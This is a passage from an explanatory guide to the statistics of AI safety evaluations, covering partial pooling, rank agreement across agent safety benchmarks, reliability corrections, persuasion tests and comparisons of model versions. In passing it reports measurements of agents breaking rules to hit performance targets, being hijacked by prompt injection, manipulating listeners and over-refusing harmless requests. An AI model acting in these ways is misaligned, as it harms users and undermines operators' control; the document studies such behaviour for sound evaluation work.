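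The analyst must also choose priors, which are distributions of plausible values chosen before seeing the data. In this example, the prior for the overall level is centred on 50% and has most of its weight between about 10% and 90%. The software combines the priors with the data by drawing thousands of plausible sets of values in four separate runs. If the runs give conflicting results, the analyst should not trust the result.

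Finally, the analyst fits alternative statistical models and compares them with WAIC, a score that estimates how well each would predict new data and penalises unnecessary complexity.

The paper's most demanding example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty. Four models attempted the tasks, two of them (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini) at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten attempts per task in most settings. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate on one task, since 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. HiBayES gives each task its own rate but assumes that the rates share a distribution, so results from the other tasks help to estimate each one. Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial distribution, which allows rates to cluster near 0% and 100%, because on most tasks a model either passed every attempt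 or failed every attempt.

This version predicted the data better than two ordinary binomial models, one with the same terms and one without reasoning effort. The second comparison does not isolate the effect of effort, because the two models also use different distributions. The estimated effects are more direct evidence. More effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not detectably on hard ones.

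Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but the GAIA example has 11,650 observations in total. It shows how to share information across many tasks with ten attempts each. It does not show how the method performs when an entire evaluation has 15 attempts and no related data.

### How partial pooling can hide a failure

Suppose testers send a chatbot fraud requests in ten languages. In nine of them, the success rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. In the tenth, Welsh, the testers have only ten requests, and four succeed.

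A beta distribution with that average and spread has the same effect as adding 40 imaginary Welsh requests, of which 2 succeed. The partially pooled estimate is therefore

$$\frac{4+2}{10+40} = 12\%.$$

The result depends on how much the other languages vary and on how many Welsh requests there are:

| Standard deviation across the other languages | Imaginary requests | Estimate from 4 of 10 | Estimate from 400 of 1,000 |
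|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 points | 10 | 22.5% | 39.7% |
| 3.4 points | 40 | 12.0% | 38.7% |
| 1.5 points | 200 | 6.7% | 34.2% |

This shortcut estimates the spread from the other nine languages. A full hierarchical model would also include the Welsh result, which would widen the spread and weaken the pull somewhat.

If Welsh is like the other languages and the high rate in the ten requests was due to chance, 12% is a better estimate than 40%. But the chatbot's safety training may have included hardly any Welsh, and the true rate may be 40%. In that case, partial pooling makes a serious failure look moderate, and the pooled 95% interval of 5% to 22% excludes the true rate, while the Wilson interval from the Welsh results alone is wide enough to include it, at 17% to 69%.

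Partial pooling reduces average error across many groups, but a safety team often cares most about the worst group. So a report should show the raw counts next to every pooled estimate and check whether each raw result is plausible under the model. If Welsh were like the other nine languages, four or more successes in ten would occur only about 0.4% of the time, which is a good reason to test more Welsh requests before publishing the pooled estimate of 12%.

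### Objections to hierarchical models

Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection that priors are subjective by arguing that others can challenge a stated prior, and that treating every success rate as equally likely is often unreasonable too. They recommend mildly informative priors and checking that these imply sensible results. Their example shows why analysts should also try different priors. Its prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its weight on values below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points near a rate of 50%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. With thousands of questions the data outweigh the prior, but with 20 per domain the prior would pull the two estimates most of the way together. Llewellyn and colleagues did vary their prior and found that only strongly informative versions changed the results.

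A related objection is that the groups may not be exchangeable, as in the Welsh example. Analysts can add known differences to the model, such as how much safety training covered each language, and pool only the remaining variation. They can also treat a factor as fixed rather than as a random draw, as Messing does with judges because testers choose them deliberately and seldom want to generalise to all possible judges. Neither approach accounts for differences that nobody has thought of.

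Readers may also be unable to check the analysis. To address this, Luettgau and colleagues provide free software and a guide to fitting the models. They also point out that simple tests rest on assumptions that people rarely examine. The software and guide help specialists, but other readers still need the raw counts and a plain statement of the model's assumptions.

One rule in the paper treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies wholly inside the other's. Even specialists should avoid this rule. Suppose one model passes 5 of 10 items, giving an interval of about 24% to 76%, and another passes 600 of 1,000, giving about 57% to 63%. The models would count as equivalent, although their true pass rates could differ by 30 points. Testers should instead compare the difference in pass rates with a margin set in advance.

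### When a simple table is enough

Often a stratified table, with a row for each group, does the job as well as a hierarchical model. The example with Claude 3.5 Sonnet needs only two rows:

| Domain | Questions | Correct | Ordinary 95% interval | HiBayES 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,257 | 47% | 44% to 50% | 44% to 49% |
| Reasoning | 6,768 | 84% | 83% to 85% | 83% to 85% |

Luettgau and colleagues call the ordinary error bars misleadingly narrow, but those bars show one standard error, while the HiBayES intervals cover 95%. At the same coverage, the intervals are almost identical. The paper rightly warns against the raw total of 78%, which is high because there are over five times as many reasoning questions. A table that leaves out the total avoids this problem. Simple tests and HiBayES also gave similar differences in the paper's comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with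 GPT-4o on four benchmarks.

A table is enough when there are only a few groups, each has enough independent items for a usefully narrow interval, and the report makes no claims about untested groups. If items have repeated responses, testers should average them within each item before calculating the interval. A hierarchical model is worthwhile when there are many small groups, when judges, prompts and models all vary at once, or when testers need to predict results for new items or groups.

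## Checking whether tests rank models in the same order

Hierarchical statistical models need item-level logs, but outsiders usually have only a table of overall scores for several AI models on several tests. Even when the scores can't be compared directly, such as a refusal rate and a severity rating out of 5, a reader can still check whether the tests rank the models in the same order. If they don't, the safest model on one test may be among the least safe on another, and a buyer who sees only one score won't know.

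### Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and Kendall's W

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. It is 1 when two tests give the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. If no models tie,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose one test ranks five chatbots 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four chatbots move by one place, so rho is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

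Kendall's tau counts pairs of models instead. Five chatbots make ten pairs, and the two tests agree about eight of them and disagree about two, so tau is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. The same rankings give 0.8 on one measure and 0.6 on the other, so a report should name the measure and never compare a rho with a tau. Where models tie, the usual version is tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}}.$$

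$C$ is the number of pairs on which the tests agree, $D$ is the number on which they disagree, $N$ is the total number of pairs, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied on each test.

Kendall's W handles any number of tests at once. Each test ranks the models, and tied models share the average of the ranks they would have taken. Add up each model's ranks. If the tests agree, some models collect low totals and others high ones. If they don't, the totals are all similar. With $m$ tests, $n$ models, and $S$ for the sum of squared distances between the totals and their mean,

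$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)-m\sum_j T_j}, \qquad T_j = \sum (t^3-t),$$

where $t$ is the number of models in each tied group on test $j$. W is 1 when all the tests give the same order. It cannot be negative, and unrelated rankings do not bring it to zero. They give an average of $1/m$, which is 0.25 for four tests.

### Four benchmarks for agents

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks, ODCV-Bench checks whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target, and AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. Llama 4 Maverick could not complete AgentHarm because access to the model was limited, so W covers the other eleven models. On all four benchmarks, a higher score is meant to indicate less safe behavior. The table gives each score with its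 rank in brackets.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 (1.5) | 1.00 (10) | 0.00 (5.5) | 0.24 (2) | 19 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 (1.5) | 0.50 (2.5) | 0.00 (5.5) | 0.36 (7.5) | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 (4) | 1.00 (10) | 0.00 (5.5) | 0.12 (1) | 20.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 (4) | 1.00 (10) | 0.00 (5.5) | 0.45 (10) | 29.5 |
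| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 (4) | 0.55 (4) | 0.00 (5.5) | 0.33 (5) | 18.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 (6) | 0.50 (2.5) | 0.00 (5.5) | 0.39 (9) | 23 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.12 (7.5) | 0.89 (6) | 0.00 (5.5) | 0.35 (6) | 25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 (7.5) | 0.97 (7.5) | 0.00 (5.5) | 0.25 (3) | 23.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 (9) | 0.76 (5) | 0.00 (5.5) | 0.36 (7.5) | 27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 (10) | 0.97 (7.5) | 0.00 (5.5) | 0.30 (4) | 27 |
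| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 (11) | 0.40 (1) | 0.02 (11) | 0.67 (11) | 34 |

The mean total is 24 and $S$ is 267. The tie terms are 36 for AgentHarm, 36 for AgentDojo, 990 for InjecAgent and 6 for ODCV-Bench, or 1,068 altogether, so

$$W = \frac{12\times 267}{16\times 1320-4\times 1068} = \frac{3204}{16848} = 0.19.$$

Without the correction for ties, $W = 0.15$. Comparing $m(n-1)W = 7.6$ with a chi-squared distribution with $n-1 = 10$ degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.67.

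Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94. The treatment of ties could explain the gap. If software puts the ten models that scored 0.00 on InjecAgent in an arbitrary order instead of giving them a shared rank, W can be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.33. Rounding in the published scores cannot explain the gap, because splitting every tie that rounding might have created still leaves W at 0.16 or more. The pairwise figures do match closely. For AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, with all twelve models, the table gives a tau-b of −0.54 and the paper reports −0.53.

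On either value of W, the four benchmarks agree no better than unrelated rankings would, but this doesn't show that they are unrelated. With four benchmarks and eleven models, p falls below 0.05 only when W reaches about 0.46. If the true correlation between the benchmarks averaged 0.25, W would typically be about 0.44, so a study of this size would miss the correlation more than half the time.

InjecAgent adds almost nothing to the comparison because ten of the eleven models let no attack through, and Grok, in last place, let through only one in 50. That one attack produces InjecAgent's rho of about 0.5 with AgentHarm and with ODCV-Bench, and about −0.5 with AgentDojo. This is a floor effect, where a test loses information because most models score near the lowest possible value. The three scores of 1.00 on AgentDojo are an example of a ceiling effect, the same problem at the top of the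 scale.

### Which way the AgentDojo scores run

Those three scores are also odd because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all 50 injection attacks on InjecAgent but, according to the table, gave in to nearly all 250 on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues consider the vulnerability real and attribute it to very capable agents following every instruction, including the injected ones.

They calculate the column as 1 minus AgentDojo's "security" score, so its meaning depends on what that score measures. NIST, which has run its own tests with AgentDojo, counts an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. If security is the share of attacks that the agent resisted, the column shows the hijacking rate and is correct as printed. If the software records a security score of 1 when the agent completes the attacker's task, the column shows the share of attacks resisted, and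 its ranking is reversed.

Reversing the column raises $S$ from 267 to 784 and gives a W of $9408/16848 = 0.56$ (p = 0.013). Grok would then be the least safe model on all four benchmarks, and the agreement would depend heavily on it. Without Grok, the remaining models all tie on InjecAgent, and the other three benchmarks give a W of 0.48 (p = 0.17), compared with an average of 0.33 for unrelated rankings.

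This evidence doesn't prove that the column is reversed. The disagreement with InjecAgent is suspicious, but the two benchmarks use different attacks and tools. Strong attacks can also produce very high success rates. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that a red-teaming exercise raised the measured success rate against an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 11% to 81%. Li and colleagues argue that the scores are sound because AgentDojo's workspaces, such as banking and travel, rank the models similarly, with a tau-b of 0.76 to 0.92 among the four workspaces that most models completed. However, reversing the scores in every workspace would not change those correlations.

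Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a ready-to-run version of the benchmark, has an option to leave out the sandbox tasks, as Li and colleagues did. Anyone with the logs can check the direction of the security score by finding a run in which the agent plainly did what the attacker wanted and seeing which value the software gave it. Until somebody does, the direction is an open question and not a demonstrated error, and 0.19 is the right figure for the table as published.

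### Seven models, then eighteen

Rank correlations from a handful of models are very unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and says which are unsafe. R-Judge's specificity score is the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless. Across seven models, specificity had a rho of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, so models that avoid harmful tasks appeared to raise more false alarms. That correlation all but disappeared when the comparison covered eighteen models (rho = +0.02).

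When the researchers drew seven of the eighteen models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a rho of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, which is about as often as unrelated rankings of seven models would. When the true rho is near zero, the standard error of the estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for eighteen. The +0.02 is therefore imprecise too, and leaving out one of the eight developers at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39.

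Wang and colleagues also found a fault in the way R-Judge scores models. Its headline figure is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, $\pi$. Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

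In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records and scored only 0.702. A ranking by F1 therefore partly reflects how readily a model labels records unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the program 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

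### Correcting for unreliability

Two tests of the same thing will rank models differently if each has too few items. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to allow for this. If the observed correlation is $\rho$ and the two tests have reliabilities $r_a$ and $r_b$, the estimated correlation without measurement noise is

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}}.$$

Reliability is the correlation a test would have with a repeat of itself. To estimate it from one run, testers split the items into random halves, score the models on each half, correlate the two sets of scores, and adjust for the halves being shorter than the full test. If the halves correlate at $r$, the full test has a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$. For example, halves that correlate at 0.70 give a reliability of 0.82.

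Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, applied this correction to nine published tests of how persuasive AI models are. In one, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, it plays a con artist who asks for money, and in a third, it tries to trick another model into saying a codeword. The researchers ran all nine tests on the same fifteen models. Wherever a test needed a simulated listener or an AI judge, they used the same one.

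Seven models came first on at least one test. The eight tests with a reliability of 0.82 or more had an average rho of 0.25 between them (95% interval 0.00 to 0.50).

For the meat test (reliability 0.82) and a test of changing opinions on social issues (0.98), the observed rho was 0.56. The correction raises it to $0.56/\sqrt{0.82\times 0.98} = 0.62$. Dementaviciute and colleagues used the lower end of each reliability interval, which makes the largest correction the data allow and gives 0.68 for this pair. Even so, the average over all pairs rose only from 0.25 to 0.29, well below their comparison value of 0.7, a common reference point for two measures of the same thing. Noise from having too few items is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement.

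The correction doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of models, and it magnifies errors when reliability is poor. If both tests have a reliability of 0.4, it multiplies the observed correlation by 2.5. A reliable test can also be consistently wrong. For example, the "always unsafe" program would get the same F1 on every run.

A detail of a test's set-up can look like noise, as it did in the ninth persuasion test, where the model argues for a wrong answer in a debate. The test's reliability was 0.74 when the researchers capped each message at 512 tokens (short pieces of text) and 0.93 when they regenerated the answers without the cap. The two resulting rankings correlated only weakly (rho = 0.21).

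### Refusals and capability

Dementaviciute and colleagues then looked at why the rankings differed. A model that refuses to persuade scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every codeword game, and both it and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every con-artist episode. When the researchers left out refused or empty attempts, the average rho rose from 0.25 to 0.34, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.14 for the increase.

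These figures count only open refusals. In one test, the model has to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, but GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When Sol argued for a false claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Scoring only the paragraphs that supported the claim raised this test's average rho with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

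A low score on such a test may therefore mean that a model is bad at manipulation or that it refuses to manipulate. A regulator who wants to know what a deployed model will do needs a score that counts refusals, while someone worried that users will remove the safeguards needs a score that excludes refusals. Excluding refusals has the same weakness as discarding cheated attempts when estimating a time horizon, because the claims a model agrees to argue for may not be typical of those it refuses.

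General capability can also create or hide agreement between tests. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. They warned that this allows "safetywashing", in which developers present a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

One way to check for this is a partial correlation, which estimates how two rankings would relate among equally capable models:

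$$\rho_{ab\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{ab}-\rho_{ac}\,\rho_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ac}^2)(1-\rho_{bc}^2)}}.$$

Dementaviciute and colleagues measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning and a test of instruction following. The opinion test had a rho of 0.90 with capability, and the meat test had 0.63. Controlling for capability reduces the correlation between these two tests from 0.56 to $(0.56-0.57)/0.34$, or about zero, so capability accounts for all of their agreement. The false-claim test has a rho of −0.57 with capability because more capable models decline it more often. Its rho with the meat test rises from −0.11 to 0.39 after controlling for capability. Across all eight tests, controlling for capability lowers the average rho from 0.25 to 0.15.

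The link to capability also depends on which score is used. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, R-Judge's F1 had a rho of +0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, while its specificity had a rho of only +0.16. A model may score well on AgentHarm because it is incapable, since the version of the score that Wang and colleagues used measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes and ignores whether it refused. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored as the safest of the eighteen models, possibly because it could not do the tasks.

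A partial correlation controls only for the capabilities that the capability tests measure. It can also remove too much. Resisting manipulation, for example, may itself require understanding, in which case part of the test's correlation with capability reflects the trait the test is meant to measure.

### Tests that share a label

Convergent validity is evidence that tests said to measure the same concept give similar results, and discriminant validity is evidence that tests of different concepts agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They sorted the benchmarks into four capability concepts and seven safety concepts, based on what each benchmark is said to measure. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which formatting problems had distorted the rankings,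 then compared model rankings on the remaining 48.

Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked them differently, and many correlations within the refusal, bias and safety detection labels were near zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues used item-level results to check whether pairs of benchmarks measure the same thing. For each pair, they hid a fifth of the pass/fail results and predicted them in two ways, giving each model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should predict hardly any better. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass is rated above a randomly chosen fail. Separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label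 and 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label. The largest gain for any combination of labels, 0.062, was between refusal and over-refusal, where models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones.

A benchmark's format mattered at least as much as the concept it was labelled as measuring. Pairs of benchmarks correlated more strongly when they shared a concept or a format (multiple choice, free text marked by exact match, or free text marked by an AI judge), but the coefficient for a shared format (0.28) was twice that for a shared concept (0.14). One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the free-text refusal tests.

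Some benchmarks may also be mislabeled. BBQ, a social bias benchmark, includes questions such as whether a man or a woman who go to the gym together is the strong one, when the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might pick the man instead of saying that the answer is unknown, but so might a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because companies often publish BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new model.

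Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are bad, because a concept may have parts that need not go together. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, and a baby can do well on one and badly on another. The labels are also broad, and the researchers assigned them themselves, so two "bias" benchmarks may not have been meant to measure the same thing.

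### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), whose two senior authors work at AISI, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The study collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and found that three underlying factors explain 77% of the variation between models.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It resembles the earlier model of ability and difficulty, with one addition:

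$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{safe}) = a_j(\theta_m-b_j).$$

Ability here means a model's tendency to give the answer that the benchmark rewards. The new term, $a_j$, is the discrimination of item $j$, meaning how sharply it separates models just above its difficulty from those just below. The researchers fitted this equation to each benchmark separately, so every model has eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying scores that could have produced the observed correlations. This step used the 134 models with a valid mark on every item.

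One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Most of the researchers' criteria favoured three factors, but one favoured two, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot settle which number is right. They also describe the factor names as summaries, not proven concepts.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models as judges |
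| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained text-comparison measure; a trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

The last column shows that the factors divide the benchmarks exactly by type of scorer. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, so by content it belongs with the refusal tests, but it groups with TruthfulQA. AdvBench, also a set of harmful requests, groups with the only other benchmark that uses string matching. Given the result on formats from Desai and colleagues, the factors may partly capture how the scorers behave. Each benchmark had only one scoring method, so the data cannot separate this explanation from one based on content. Scoring all the saved responses with a single judge and repeating the analysis would test it.

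Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether a single ability could explain models' results on one of these benchmarks, HarmBench. It was the only one of four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public suite of tests, that could still separate the 81 models. Its pass rate was 67%, while the other three showed a ceiling effect, with pass rates of 92% to 94%. On held-out answers, the best statistical model with one ability gave the observed results a typical probability of 72%. One with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text gave them 77%. The improvement was modest but held up across repeated splits of the data, so a model's HarmBench score appears to blend at least two tendencies.

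### Why the studies differ

These results conflict less than they appear to. Factor analysis treats a strong negative correlation as a strong relationship. OR-Bench-Hard belongs to the refusal factor because it ranks models in nearly the opposite order to HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Benchmarks that share a factor can therefore lead a buyer to choose different models. A single score fits poorly in this study too, since one factor leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

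Agreement also depends on which benchmarks are compared. Five of the eight in the item response study consist of harmful requests, and HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which are very similar, correlate at 0.89. The four agent benchmarks cover misuse, prompt injection and rule-breaking under pressure, so there is no strong reason to expect them all to rank models in the same order. Agent tests can agree when they measure similar behavior. Wang and colleagues found a rho of +0.72 between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test after adjusting for knowledge, although with only 19 models the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

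Two studies may use different items from the same benchmark. Stewart and colleagues used 398 HarmBench items, of which 100 asked for copyrighted text. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296, which suggests they left out the copyright requests. Omitting them would make HarmBench look more like a test of one thing.

A wide range of models also makes agreement look stronger. The item response study included models from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and most tests can separate the extremes. In the persuasion study, the average rho was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines, most of them small, and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Five models are very few, but a drop is expected when the range narrows. If two tests correlate at 0.6 across all models, the correlation falls to about 0.35 in a group selected to have half the spread of scores on one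 test. A high correlation over a mixed set of models is therefore weak evidence that the tests agree on the few models a buyer is likely to be choosing between.

The 192 models include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family, and related models tend to answer alike, so the sample contains fewer than 192 independent observations. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families when they calculate intervals for their rank correlations, which is better than treating each version as a separate observation.

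### Telling the causes apart

When two tests rank models differently, the cause may be noise, a fault in one of the tests, or a real difference in what the tests measure. Testers can't tell which from low agreement alone, so they have to look for other evidence.

| Possible cause | What to do | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few items | Split the items in half, estimate reliability and correct the correlation | The halves disagree, and the correction raises the correlation a great deal |
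| Too few models | Recalculate with one model, then one developer, left out at a time | The correlation changes sign or moves by several tenths |
| Floor or ceiling effect | Count the ties and the scores near 0% or 100% | Most of the models share a rank |
| Reversed or badly built score | Score some runs with an obvious outcome, and a dummy that always gives the same answer | An obvious failure gets a good mark, or the dummy beats real models |
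| Different ways of scoring | Mark the saved responses to both tests with one judge | Agreement rises |
| Refusals | Calculate the ranking with refusals counted as zero and with them left out | The order changes |
| General capability | Measure capability on the same models and calculate partial correlations | Agreement appears or disappears |
| Different concepts | Compare each test with others that claim to measure the same thing | Each test agrees with its own group and not with the other |

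The order of the rows matters because a disagreement can't be attributed to different concepts of safety while one column's scores may still run in the opposite direction from the others. A difference in concept is also the hardest cause to establish, because a test that agrees with no other test may measure something new or nothing at all.

The evidence from the four agent benchmarks falls well short of what the last row requires, because InjecAgent has a floor effect, the direction of the AgentDojo column is unconfirmed, and eleven models are too few to detect moderate agreement. The original conclusion that the benchmarks measure independent dimensions of safety could still be right, but W cannot establish it. The persuasion study comes closer, because much disagreement remains after it addresses reliability, checks a second judge and a second listener, separates refusals and measures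 capability. Its five tests of honest persuasion agree with one another at 0.56 on average, while the three tests of manipulation show almost no agreement with those (0.06) or with one another (0.03). This pattern suggests that the tests measure different concepts and that "manipulation" covers more than one. Dementaviciute and colleagues call it only indicative, because they tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight tests and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of attempts.

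## Comparing versions of a model

A lower failure rate after a model update doesn't prove that the update worked, because usually more than the model has changed between the two scores. The developer may change both the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) and the safeguards around them at the same time. The testers may also replace some items, switch to another judge, change the set-up, or get better at drawing out the behaviour they are looking for. The difference between the two published scores combines the effects of all these changes.

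A change of set-up can help one model and hurt another. When METR (2026) moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Claude's horizon was 1.3 times o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times in Inspect. The intervals around all four estimates are wide. Of the five models, only o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly differently in the two programs, and both did better in Vivaria.

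Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's behaviour. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from before February 2025, leaves open how much elicitation to do for each model and how that affects comparisons. If testers spend a month learning how to prompt the old version and two days on the new one, the new one may look safer only because they know it less well. AISI also warns that testers will overestimate a model if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so they should use separate tasks for each.

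Keeping the set-up identical also has a drawback, because it can hide part of the difference between an old version and a new one. In its suite of short cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what models can do, and that recent models gain the most from larger budgets. A test with a fixed budget estimates what changes for a user who switches versions and alters nothing else. To estimate how much more a determined attacker could do, testers should give each version the set-up that suits it best. A report should state which of these two effects it estimates.

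### Three attempts in ten, then six

AISI tested two checkpoints (saved snapshots) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps across all 10, and the newer one completed it in 6 of 10.

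| Checkpoint | Finished | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

Fisher's exact test suits counts this small. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the checkpoints were equally capable, those nine successes would be equally likely to fall on any of the 20 attempts, and the chance that exactly $x$ of them fell on the earlier checkpoint would be

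$$\Pr(x) = \binom{10}{x}\binom{10}{9-x}\Big/\binom{20}{9}.$$

For $x = 3$ this is 25,200/167,960, or 15.0%. Adding the more lopsided results, $x = 2$, 1 and 0, brings the total to 18.5%. Results equally lopsided in the other direction are just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 12 points in favour of the earlier checkpoint to 60 points in favour of the newer one.

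A report can therefore say that the newer checkpoint succeeded in more attempts, 6 of 10 against 3 of 10, and that chance could explain the gap. It should not say that the update doubled the success rate or that it made no difference, because ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show either. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a test with this many attempts would give a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in eight. With the earlier checkpoint at 3 of 10, the newer one would have needed 9 of 10 to reach that threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 50 attempts per checkpoint, which is expensive when an attempt can use 100 million tokens.

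AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, adds some evidence. The earlier checkpoint never finished it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. One success is enough for a report to state that the newer checkpoint can complete this range. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, which AISI does not state, an exact test that combines the two ranges gives a p-value of 0.07. That makes a real improvement more plausible but gives little information about its size.

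### Running both versions side by side

In a better design, testers run the old and new versions on the same items, in the same week, with the same judge, so that they can compare the versions item by item. They should mix the order of the runs so that a server fault or a change in an outside service affects both versions alike, and hide from the judge which version wrote each response.

Suppose both versions answer the same 200 harmful requests once each:

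| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Old version unsafe | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Both versions give unsafe answers to 30 requests, or 15%, so reporting only the averages would show no change. But the answers to 20 requests went from safe to unsafe, and the answers to another 20 went from unsafe to safe. If the new failures concern self-harm and the fixed ones concern fraud, the update makes the model riskier for a counselling service but safer for a bank.

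A request can switch between safe and unsafe answers even if the update changed nothing, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If each of 200 requests had a 15% chance of an unsafe answer from either version, an average of $200 \times 2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 = 51$ requests would switch by chance. Testers can measure this chance switching by running the old version twice on the same requests. If 12 requests switch between those two runs and 40 switch between the old and new versions, the update probably caused most of those 40 switches.

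To test whether the average changed, only the requests that switched matter. Let $b$ be the number that went from safe to unsafe and $c$ the number that went the other way, out of $n$ requests. The change in the unsafe rate and its standard error are

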